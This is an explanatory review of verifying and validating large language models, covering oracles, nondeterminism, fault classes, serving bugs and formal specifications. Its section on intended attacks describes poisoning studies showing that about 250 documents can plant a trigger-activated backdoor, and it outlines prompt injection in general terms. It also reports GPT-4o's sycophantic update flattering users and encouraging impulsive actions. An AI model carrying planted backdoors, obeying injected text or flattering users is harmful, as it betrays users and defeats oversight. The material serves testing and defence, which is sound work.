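# Verification and validation of large language models: testing, formal verification, runtime monitoring and ethical use

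## What verification and validation mean for a language model

Verification and validation are how engineers check that a system is fit for use. Verification compares the system with a specification, a statement of what the system must or must not do that is precise enough to check. Validation checks whether the system meets its users' needs in the setting where they use it. Both terms come from conventional engineering, where the professional body IEEE maintains a standard for verifying and validating software and hardware.

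Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to check in either way. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) examines how the established methods might extend to them. It groups the methods under four headings: falsification and evaluation, verification, runtime monitoring, and regulation and ethical use. It also found that researchers had catalogued many ways language models fail but had built few tools for checking a model systematically.

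### Definitions from conventional software

Suppose a public library orders a program that calculates fines for late books. The written requirement is 20 cents for each day after the due date, up to 5 dollars. To verify the program, a tester checks that it charges 60 cents for a book three days late and 5 dollars for one forty days late. The program can pass every such check and still fail validation. If the library closes on Sundays, the program fines readers for days when they could not return a book. The fault is in the requirement, so comparing the program with the requirement will not reveal it.

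NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a standard on AI testing, makes the same distinction. It defines both verification and validation as types of evaluation, and testing as one of many methods for carrying them out. Validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, its context and the organisation's requirements. The developer of an AI model seldom knows what resellers and end users will do with it, while end users know the setting but lack the developer's technical insight. NIST still listed the text as a draft outline in August 2026.

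A tester also needs an oracle, a procedure for deciding whether an output is acceptable. For the library program, the tester can calculate the fine by hand. The tester can then attempt falsification, the search for inputs on which the system violates its specification. A single wrong fine shows that the program is faulty, but correct fines show only that it handles the cases tested.

A verifier tries to close that gap by proving a statement about all inputs at once. It is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. Suppose the library program computes a reader's balance as the fine minus the payment, and accepts only payments that equal the fine. The balance is then always zero. A verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity starts with a fine and a payment that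 each lie between 0 and 5 dollars, and correctly computes that the balance lies between −5 and 5 dollars. It cannot prove that the balance never falls below zero, because it does not keep track of the fact that the payment equals the fine.

Designers of neural network verifiers face the same choice. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing verifiers into those that are sound but incomplete, those that are complete, and those whose guarantees hold only with a stated probability.

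### How a language model generates a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One calculation through the network, called a forward pass, takes the prompt and any text generated so far and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the next forward pass. It stops when it picks an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

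The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of conditional probabilities. For a prompt *p* and a response made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ:

P(t₁ … tₙ | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

If someone asks whether the library opens on Sundays, a model might give "No" a probability of 0.6, a full stop after it 0.9, and the end-of-sequence token after that 0.95. The response "No." then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51. The probabilities of all possible responses to one prompt make up the model's output distribution. This distribution is too large to list in full, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of twenty tokens. Most of these sequences have almost no probability, but Wadhwa and colleagues point out that together they form a tail that can contain violations sampling rarely finds.

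Temperature is a setting that reshapes the next-token distribution before the software draws a token from it. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

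The same prompt gives different answers mainly because the model draws tokens at random. Answers often still vary at a temperature of 0, which removes the random drawing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this remaining variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and all later text depends on that choice. The server would repeat its answers exactly if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no single user can arrange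 that.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's account of the lab's work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. The remedy is to keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

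Testers who reach a model through a company's interface have less control. The Nette web framework's documentation, *Options and Reasoning Effort*, states that the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on return an error if a request sets the temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting. A tester who requests a temperature of 0 from Gemini may therefore wrongly believe the randomness is gone.

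### The life of a model and the four techniques

Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the internet, and pre-train the model to predict it. They then adapt the model through instruction tuning, in which it learns from examples of tasks and instructions, and alignment tuning, in which they adjust it towards human values such as honesty and harmlessness. Alignment tuning often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and developers train a reward function on those judgements, then adjust the model so that its outputs score well. Huang and colleagues add a step they call utilisation improvement, which covers techniques such as putting worked examples in the prompt.

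Developers then evaluate the model by measuring its basic abilities, running public benchmarks and analysing what could go wrong in the intended application. If it misses the criteria, they return to one of the training steps. Otherwise, they deploy it on its own website or inside another product such as a search engine, usually behind a guardrail that blocks certain requests. They continue to update the model after deployment. Huang and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found marked changes in behaviour, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Inherent issues, intended attacks and unintended bugs can enter at various points in this process.

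Falsification, evaluation and verification all belong to the evaluation stage, but Huang and colleagues reserve verification for models that have already come through falsification, because it takes so many resources. This order is also logical. If a specification forbids a response outright, one instance of that response refutes the claim that the model complies, and trying to prove the claim would be wasted effort. A search that finds no forbidden response doesn't prove that the model complies. If a model gives a forbidden response to some prompt once in 10,000 times, a tester who draws 100 responses to that prompt has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Verification is worth the effort for failures that a quick search is likely to miss.

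This scheme uses explanation methods in parallel with falsification to show, in terms people can follow, why a model gave a particular output. When a tester finds a failure, an explanation can point to its root cause, which developers need to know before they can choose the training step to repeat. Failures also help check the explanations, because a useful explanation has to differ between cases where the model fails and cases where it succeeds. In 2023 these methods were weak for large models. For example, Huang and colleagues note that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's answers, but this effect still needed explaining.

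Runtime monitoring takes place during deployment, when a separate component checks the system's inputs, internal values, outputs or actions as it runs. Huang and colleagues argue for monitoring on the grounds that verification takes too much computation for large models and that users bring a model into situations its training data did not cover. Regulation and ethical use apply throughout the life of the model. The argument for including them in a technical framework is that it may be impossible to build a language model that nobody can abuse, in which case technical checks are necessary but not sufficient.

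### Why the classical methods do not carry over

Size is the most obvious obstacle. Most verifiers for small neural networks are white-box methods, which take the model's weights as input and calculate layer by layer what the network can output. Huang and colleagues judged this impractical for models with billions of weights and urged research on black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. NIST also states that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable. Engineers can test a large conventional program by testing small units and then the connections between them, but NIST notes that AI models are difficult to break into parts that an evaluator can assess separately.

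Black-box testing is difficult for language models because texts have no natural order. Many methods for generating test cases depend on ordered inputs. For example, if the fine for a late library book reaches its limit at 25 days, a tester would try 24, 25 and 26 days. With prompts, it is hard to say which one lies between two others, or where the boundary between good and bad behaviour would be.

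Because a language model's outputs can be random, the property to verify is the probability that it responds acceptably to a given prompt. Huang and colleagues explain testing by treating the model as a function that returns one output for each input, and counting how many input-output pairs pass the oracle. They acknowledge elsewhere that a real model can return different outputs for the same input, so a prompt that passes once may fail when run again. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that existing verifiers for neural networks assume a fixed relation between input and output, and cannot handle a random choice at each token.

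Requirements are also harder to specify for a language model. The library's requirement fits in one sentence, but no one has written a complete formal definition of a harmful answer. NIST expects that some requirements will never become precise enough to verify, and that evaluation may never fully settle some disputed ethical objectives. Wadhwa and colleagues instead choose an oracle that a computer can run, such as a program that scans generated code for known weaknesses, and prove statements relative to it. Such a proof can be sound and still concern the wrong property, as with the Sunday fines, and only validation can catch that error.

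Nobody has fully inspected the training data either. Developers of earlier machine-learning systems mostly used well-known, structured datasets. A language model's training data may be unavailable to an outside evaluator, and NIST adds that it may be too extensive to review. This undermines methods that compare new inputs with the training data. For example, testing a monitor that warns of unfamiliar inputs requires inputs known to be unfamiliar, and Huang and colleagues point out that nobody can identify such inputs without the training data.

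### What was missing in 2023

Huang and colleagues reported a "conspicuous absence" of research on verifying large language models. The methods they could review certified smaller models, chiefly text classifiers, against changes such as swapping a word for a synonym, and even the black-box versions did not scale up. They first stated that no work existed on runtime monitoring of large language models, then qualified this by noting that some researchers had monitored for unfamiliar inputs and for consistency with a store of facts. They knew of no monitors for errors in reasoning or code, or for attacks such as poisoned training data. The field also lacked a definition of unfamiliar inputs that fitted models which generate text, since existing work concerned classifiers. In their view, regulations lacked the workable measures that industrial standards usually contain. They cited more than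 370 works but said that they did not aim for completeness, so these gaps reflect the judgement of specialists rather than a systematic search.

Some of the gaps have since narrowed. For five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, Wadhwa and colleagues computed sound bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies an oracle. This is compatible with NIST's scepticism, because a bound for one prompt does not cover the model's behaviour on other prompts.

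*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, found by searching six databases, on specification, verification and enforcement for agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. It rates runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety rules and the writing of specifications as the bottleneck. No approach it examined was sound, complete and scalable while also keeping the agent useful and its specification true to what people meant. It gives the evidence for seven of the nine main claims in this literature the lowest grade of certainty, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

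## Faults to look for: inherent issues, intended attacks and unintended bugs

Huang and colleagues sort the known faults of language models into three classes. An inherent issue, such as factual error, is a weakness that developers can gradually reduce with more data or better training methods but cannot readily remove. An intended attack is a failure that someone deliberately causes at some stage of the model's life. An unintended bug is a developer's mistake that has serious consequences but could be fixed with better training data or a more carefully designed interface.

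Inherent issues and bugs can enter at any stage, while each kind of attack usually enters at a particular stage. A fault may not appear until long after it enters. For example, text that an attacker plants on a website before data collection may have no effect until a user types a certain phrase into the finished product. Other faults enter when engineers change the servers after release, so evaluation before release cannot find them.

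### Inherent issues

Inherent issues include factual errors, which are outputs that contradict the truth, and reasoning errors, which are mistakes in calculation or inference. They also include problems that checking outputs would not reveal, such as the 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity used to train GPT-3.

Error rates apply only to the models tested and soon go out of date. In August 2023, Huang and colleagues told five chatbots that Adam's wife is Eve and his daughter is Alice, and asked what Alice is to Eve. Four answered "granddaughter", and only GPT-4 gave the expected answer, "daughter", which assumes that Alice is not a stepdaughter. In their survey, they attributed such mistakes to models matching questions to their training text instead of reasoning. That explanation predates reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which generate long workings before they answer.

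*Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that some errors will remain however good the training is. The argument starts from the number of operations a model performs. A model represents each token as a list of *d* numbers and compares every token in the prompt with every other, so a prompt of *N* tokens takes roughly N² × d operations, regardless of its content. A version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether about renewable energy or an equation.

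Some tasks need more steps than this. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications, and listing every string of *k* tokens from a set of *n* takes nᵏ steps. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems can be solved in a given number of steps but not in a sufficiently smaller number. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will unavoidably hallucinate when its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where *n* is smaller than *N*. They extend the argument to agents that check each other's work. An agent that checked the shortest route through 20 cities against every alternative would have to examine about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes.

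The premise is sound, since nothing can finish a calculation in fewer steps than it requires. The conclusion is too strong, even for a model that answers at once. Because *n* is smaller than *N*, n³ can exceed N² × d only if *n* is larger than *d*, which is in the thousands in current models. A 17-token prompt allows an *n* of at most 16, and 16³ is 4,096 steps, far fewer than the 109 billion operations available. Also, n³ is only the number of steps the usual method takes, and mathematicians have known since 1969 how to multiply large matrices in fewer.

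Generated reasoning weakens the argument further, because the limit on computation applies to each forward pass, and the model runs a new pass for every token it writes. The model can therefore write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes. Multiplying two 10 × 10 matrices takes 1,000 multiplications. At ten tokens each, the working would fill 10,000 tokens, and Sikka and Sikka mention models that accept a million. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices would take a billion multiplications, far too many to write out. A limit remains, but it depends on how much working the model can produce.

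Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models overcome the bound they describe, though they call this an intuition and leave the rigorous analysis for later. They give two reasons. The first is that a single reasoning step may need too much computation, but this does not apply to tasks that divide into small steps, such as matrix multiplication. The second, which is stronger, is that models cannot generate enough tokens for many complex tasks. They cite work at Apple on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving a stack of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take more than a million.

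With tools, the model only has to write a short program that does the calculation. For the route through 20 cities, dynamic programming, a textbook method, needs about 400 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can manage. The much larger figure holds only if the checker uses no shortcuts, as Sikka and Sikka state. They also accept that combined systems can do more than a single model, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that covers agents, since agents usually have tools.

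The theorem does not predict an error rate, because it counts an answer that is right by luck as a hallucination. It also does not explain factual errors, since models can get the author of a novel wrong even though recalling it takes little calculation. It is useful in practice as a warning about task size, so testers should try the same kind of task at increasing sizes. They should also record how much working the model could write and which tools it had, because a score for the model alone may not hold for a product that can run code.

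### Intended attacks

In data poisoning, an attacker puts misleading text where developers will collect it for training, and the model learns wrong or biased answers. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay after one day because users had taught it to produce racist messages.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Attackers can plant one by poisoning the training data or altering the model's weights.

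Prompt injection attacks usually happen after a model is released. The developer's instructions and the material the model has to process reach it as a single text, and the model may treat part of the material as an instruction. The attacker can be the user, or the author of a web page that the model retrieves for someone else. A successful attack may make the model reveal its private instructions or pursue the attacker's goal.

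Personal details enter a model's training data when developers collect text from the internet, mostly without the consent of the people concerned, or when a service stores conversations for later training. An attacker can then extract these details by getting the finished model to repeat them. A related attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a given item was in the training data. Even that can be sensitive, for example if the data came from a clinic's patients.

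Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models seemed less at risk, because even a small percentage of a very large dataset is a great deal of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, which earlier research had found to be efficient. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. To separate the effect of model size from that of data volume, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They ran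 each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, producing 72 models.

Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents to train models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text are, so random text scores high. At an increase of 50, the text was already visibly worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

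The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, a backdoor switched a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights from English to German. In the other, a backdoor planted during fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on that backdoor.

Randomly inspecting the training data is a poor defence against so few documents. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document had 1,000 tokens. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the 250.

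The experiments used small models and simple effects, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive the later tuning that turns a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), planted behaviour survived clean tuning in models of up to 4 billion weights, and capability tests on clean inputs did not reveal it.

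Searching a trained model for triggers is only partly effective. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested such a search on competition data for a model with 1.4 billion weights, with full access to the weights. The search found inputs that set off the planted behaviour about 99 percent of the time, but recovered only about 17 percent of the attacker's real triggers, against a baseline of 14 percent. A filter that blocked the recovered triggers would therefore miss most of the real ones. Maloyan concludes that controlling the data before training should take priority.

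### Unintended bugs

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user information. The library shared a pool of connections among many requests. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. Usually this caused an error, but if the leftover data matched the expected type, the server accepted it and showed it to the wrong person.

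A server change at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March caused a surge in cancelled requests and made the fault much more frequent. The fault may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. Huang and colleagues leave out the nine-hour window, which makes the exposure look wider. OpenAI repaired the library and added a check that returned data belong to the user who requested them. Testing the language model could not have revealed this fault, because the model had no part in it. Conventional software methods can check the requirement that was violated, that no user receives another user's data.

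Huang and colleagues expected more incidents like it. In October 2026, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that a storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the files also included business documents. The investigators did not confirm any malicious access.

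Bugs in the software that runs a model can be much harder to recognise. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first and, after a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers, 16 percent in the worst hour. The second gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third, a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions), sometimes made the software discard the most probable token when choosing the next one.

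The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size, the preceding operations and even whether debugging tools were in use, so the same prompt could succeed once and then fail. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

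Another set of faults followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about its coding tool and two related products to three changes. One was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). Another change told the model to be less wordy and made its code worse when combined with other instructions. Anthropic reversed it after four days. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. The software interface that outside developers use was unaffected, so a tester who checked the model only through that interface would have missed these faults.

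On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that it had finished releasing three days earlier. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

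Standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but no pre-release test measured it, so the requirement had no oracle, meaning a way to judge whether the model met it. Users' short-term approval was a poor guide to what they needed.

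### Faults that fit more than one class

The sycophantic update is hard to classify. It was a bug because developers caused the sycophancy by mistake and could withdraw the update. But the underlying tendency is closer to an inherent issue, because training a model on people's approval can make it say what pleases them. Restoring the old version ended the incident but did not remove that tendency.

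Bias is also hard to classify. Huang and colleagues call it a bug because high-quality training data could resolve it, but they also say that more data gradually reduces inherent issues, so both definitions include the same remedy. A clearer test is whether developers can show that the repair is complete. OpenAI could check that each reply reached the right user, but a developer who retrains a model on different text can show only that the measured bias has fallen. Bias absorbed from a large body of human writing is therefore better treated as an inherent issue. But if a faulty filter had removed every document in one dialect, the resulting bias would be a bug, because developers could correct the filter.

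The survey lists sensitivity to small changes in wording or spelling under attacks. It cites evidence that changing a single character could mislead ChatGPT. An ordinary typing mistake can do the same. The weakness is in the model either way, but what a tester should measure depends on the source of the change. For typing mistakes, the tester should measure how often the model fails on realistic errors. For attacks, a low average failure rate offers little reassurance, because an attacker will search for a change that works.

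A bug can also make an attack possible. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reports a flaw in the web version of ChatGPT that could have let an outsider read a user's private chats after the user opened a shared conversation. Security researchers, who had tested the flaw only on their own accounts, reported it on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI finished fixing it on 26 October. Harm would have required both the developers' mistake and an attacker's intent.

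A tester cannot always tell the class of a fault from the output, as the serving faults of 2025 show. A wrong token looks the same whether the model gave it a high probability or faulty software selected it. Comparing results with a reference can separate the two cases. Anthropic's engineers, for example, found that the code affected by the compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors. Without such a comparison, a tester might record a repairable bug as an inherent limit of the model.

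The choice of technique therefore depends more on where a fault enters and what triggers it than on its class. The pairings below are judgements, and several faults need more than one technique.

| Fault | Stage of entry | Technique best placed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Pre-training and later tuning | Evaluation against trusted facts |
| Reasoning error | Training, or generation when the working is too short | Evaluation on tasks of increasing size with answers a program can check |
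| Bias | Data collection and tuning | Evaluation that compares answers to prompts differing only in the group they mention |
| Sycophancy | Alignment tuning | A dedicated evaluation, together with expert trials before release |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | Training | Falsification; verification where the model is small enough |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Data collection, training or alteration of the weights | Control of data sources before training, since tests without the trigger look normal |
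| Prompt injection | Deployment, through prompts or retrieved text | Falsification by a team that plays the attacker, then runtime monitoring |
| Extraction of private data | Data collection or storage of conversations | Falsification before release and monitoring of outputs afterwards |
| Exposure of one user's data to another | Deployment, in the surrounding software | Conventional software verification and security testing |
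| Serving fault | Deployment, after any server change | Comparison with a reference implementation and continuous evaluation of the live system |

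## Stating what the model should do: specifications and oracles

Suppose the library adds a chatbot built on a language model and asks a tester to confirm that it is harmless. The tester cannot start until "harmless" is defined more precisely. Searching for failures requires a rule for recognising one, proving a property requires a statement to prove, and a runtime monitor requires a condition that triggers it. The same answer about the dose at which a common painkiller becomes dangerous is useful to a parent reading a label and risky for someone in despair. "Helpful" has the same problem, because it depends on what the user was trying to do.

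Automated fact-checking has the same difficulty. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works and concluded that the task has no formal specification. Programs already match new claims to earlier checks and write justifications for their verdicts, but nobody has stated when a match or a justification is correct. The closest thing to a specification is the routine professional fact-checkers follow. Four of the five commitments in their code of principles govern the procedure rather than the verdict, for example by requiring enough detail about sources for readers to repeat the check. A tester can borrow this approach by checking whether each answer names a source, which is easy even when the answer's truth is hard to check.

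### Forms of specification and oracle

For some properties, no program can give the right answer in every case. Wadhwa and colleagues note, for example, that no algorithm can correctly decide, for all possible code, whether the code is secure. A practical oracle therefore replaces the property people care about with one that a computer or a person can decide. The table applies the main forms of oracle to the library's chatbot.

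| Form | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| String rule | The response contains no word from a banned list | Misses paraphrases and flags innocent uses |
| Static analysis | Code that the chatbot writes contains no known weakness | Misses weaknesses outside its list of patterns |
| Trained classifier | A smaller model scores the response for abuse | Errs on text unlike its training examples |
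| Language model as judge | A second model grades the response against instructions | Can miss whole kinds of failure |
| Human labels | Librarians mark each answer as acceptable or not | Labellers are slow and disagree |
| Written behaviour document | "Be patient with readers" | Gives no procedure for deciding |
| Temporal-logic formula | The chatbot never renews a loan before the reader confirms | May not mean what its author intended |

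String rules and static analysers give the same verdict every time and need little computation, so a tester can run them on millions of responses. Classifiers, language-model judges and people can take account of meaning, but their verdicts are harder to predict. Wadhwa and colleagues accept a language model as judge only if it runs deterministically. Testers usually measure the other oracles against human labels, so labelling mistakes carry over into those measurements. Where no oracle can judge a single answer, testers can still check relations between several outputs.

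Detecting violations of a behaviour document requires an oracle. OpenAI, for example, had a rule against sycophancy but did not test for it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, guides a model with written principles. Dantas and colleagues count 58 of them and point out that two principles may conflict. Because the principles have no formal meaning, nobody can prove that the model complies with any of them.

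Linear temporal logic, the most common variety of temporal logic, adds a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". G p means p holds at every step, F p means p holds at some step, and X p means p holds at the next step. p U q means p holds until q does, so "No renewal until the reader confirms" is written as (not renew) U confirm.

Even this short formula is slightly wrong, because the operator U also requires the confirmation to come eventually. The formula is therefore false for a conversation in which the reader never confirms and the chatbot rightly never renews. A weaker version of the operator removes this requirement. Formulas this precise suit actions, which software can log as distinct events, but not patience, which nobody knows how to log. Developers can build monitors for agents directly from the formulas.

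### Safety properties

In formal methods, a safety property is a requirement whose violation no later token can repair. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines it through the set of bad responses, Λ. If a sequence *y* is in Λ, every longer sequence that begins with *y* must also be in Λ. The paper compares a violation to a robot hitting an obstacle, which nothing the robot does afterwards can undo.

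"The response never contains a reader's home address" is a safety property, because once the address appears, later text cannot undo the violation. "The response names a source" is instead a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A response that does not yet include a source may still include one later.

The distinction determines what a checker may conclude from an unfinished response. With a safety property, the checker can stop at the first violation and count every possible continuation as a failure, which saves a great deal of computation. Not every oracle allows this. For example, a classifier might flag "The fine is 50 cents a day" but accept the response once it continues "according to an old leaflet, but it is now 20 cents". A checker that stopped early would count this acceptable response as a failure. Wadhwa and colleagues avoid the problem by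 consulting the oracle only on complete responses.

Safety properties also cannot express everything users need. A chatbot that always returns an empty response satisfies every safety property that any response can satisfy, so it would meet a specification made up only of prohibitions.

### Correcting a failure rate for oracle errors

An oracle can miss real failures and can flag acceptable responses. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of real failures that it flags, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that it flags. If the true failure rate is *t*, the measured rate *m* combines the two:

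m = d × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

t = (m − f) / (d − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates, provided *d* exceeds *f*.

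Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are failures, and the oracle flags 90 percent of failures (*d*) and 2 percent of acceptable responses (*f*). It then flags 90 failures and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable responses. The measured failure rate is 2.88 percent, almost three times the true rate of 1 percent, and more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms. The correction gives the true rate, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01.

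In practice the tester has to estimate *d* and *f*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a calibration set, a sample with known correct labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the estimate of *f* matters most when failures are rare. In the example, setting *f* at 2.5 percent instead of 2 would cut the corrected rate to 0.43 percent, while setting *d* at 80 percent instead of 90 would raise it only to 1.13 percent. Estimating a false-positive rate of 2 percent to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 responses that people have judged acceptable.

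Real calibration sets can be much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In the calibration set, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a measured false-positive rate of 3.2 percent. With so few pairs, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to about 9 percent. The study included this uncertainty in its error margins. Uncertainty of that size is tolerable when measuring something common, but it would be far larger than a failure rate of 1 percent.

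The formula also gives a negative corrected rate, which is impossible, when the measured rate is below *f*. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes this limitation for medical tests. With *f* at 2 percent and a measured rate of 1.5 percent, the result is −0.57 percent. If *d* is close to *f*, the formula divides by a number near zero, so small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result.

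Reusing old values of *d* and *f* for a new model creates a less visible problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this assumes the judge makes the same errors on both models. Suppose the new model also fails 1 percent of the time, but its failures are subtler and the judge detects only 60 percent of them. The measured rate falls to 2.58 percent, and correcting it with the old values gives 0.66 percent. The new model appears to fail a third less often, although its true failure rate is the same.

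No correction to a judge's results can recover failures that the judge cannot recognise. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model judge that screened conversations from deployed transaction-handling agents. It detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. On one dataset it reported no defects, so there was no measured rate to scale up. A low overall detection rate can hide patterns that the judge never detects, and screening more conversations of the same kind would not reveal them.

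### Translating plain language into formal statements

A formal statement removes much of the doubt about the oracle, but few people are trained to write one. Language models can draft formal statements from ordinary text, and a parser can check whether a draft is syntactically valid, meaning it follows the grammar of the formal language. It is much harder to establish whether the draft is semantically correct, meaning it has the same meaning as the original text.

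Dantas and colleagues see specification as the bottleneck, partly because only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a planning language were semantically correct on a benchmark reported in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). Each task describes a situation and a goal in English, such as rearranging stacked blocks. The model has to express them in PDDL, a language that planning programs read to work out a sequence of actions. The benchmark turns the model's version and a reference version into graphs of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the graphs match, so different names for the same blocks do not count as errors.

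Of the problems GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 percent were syntactically valid and 94.4 percent were solvable, but only 24.8 percent were correct. The 34.2 percent is for the best model that Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, so the range describes only two models. A tester who checked only that a planner could solve each problem would have wrongly accepted about 70 percent of GPT-4o's output. Some of these errors were relatively minor. The models often declared object types that the task did not use, and scores rose when the graders ignored types.

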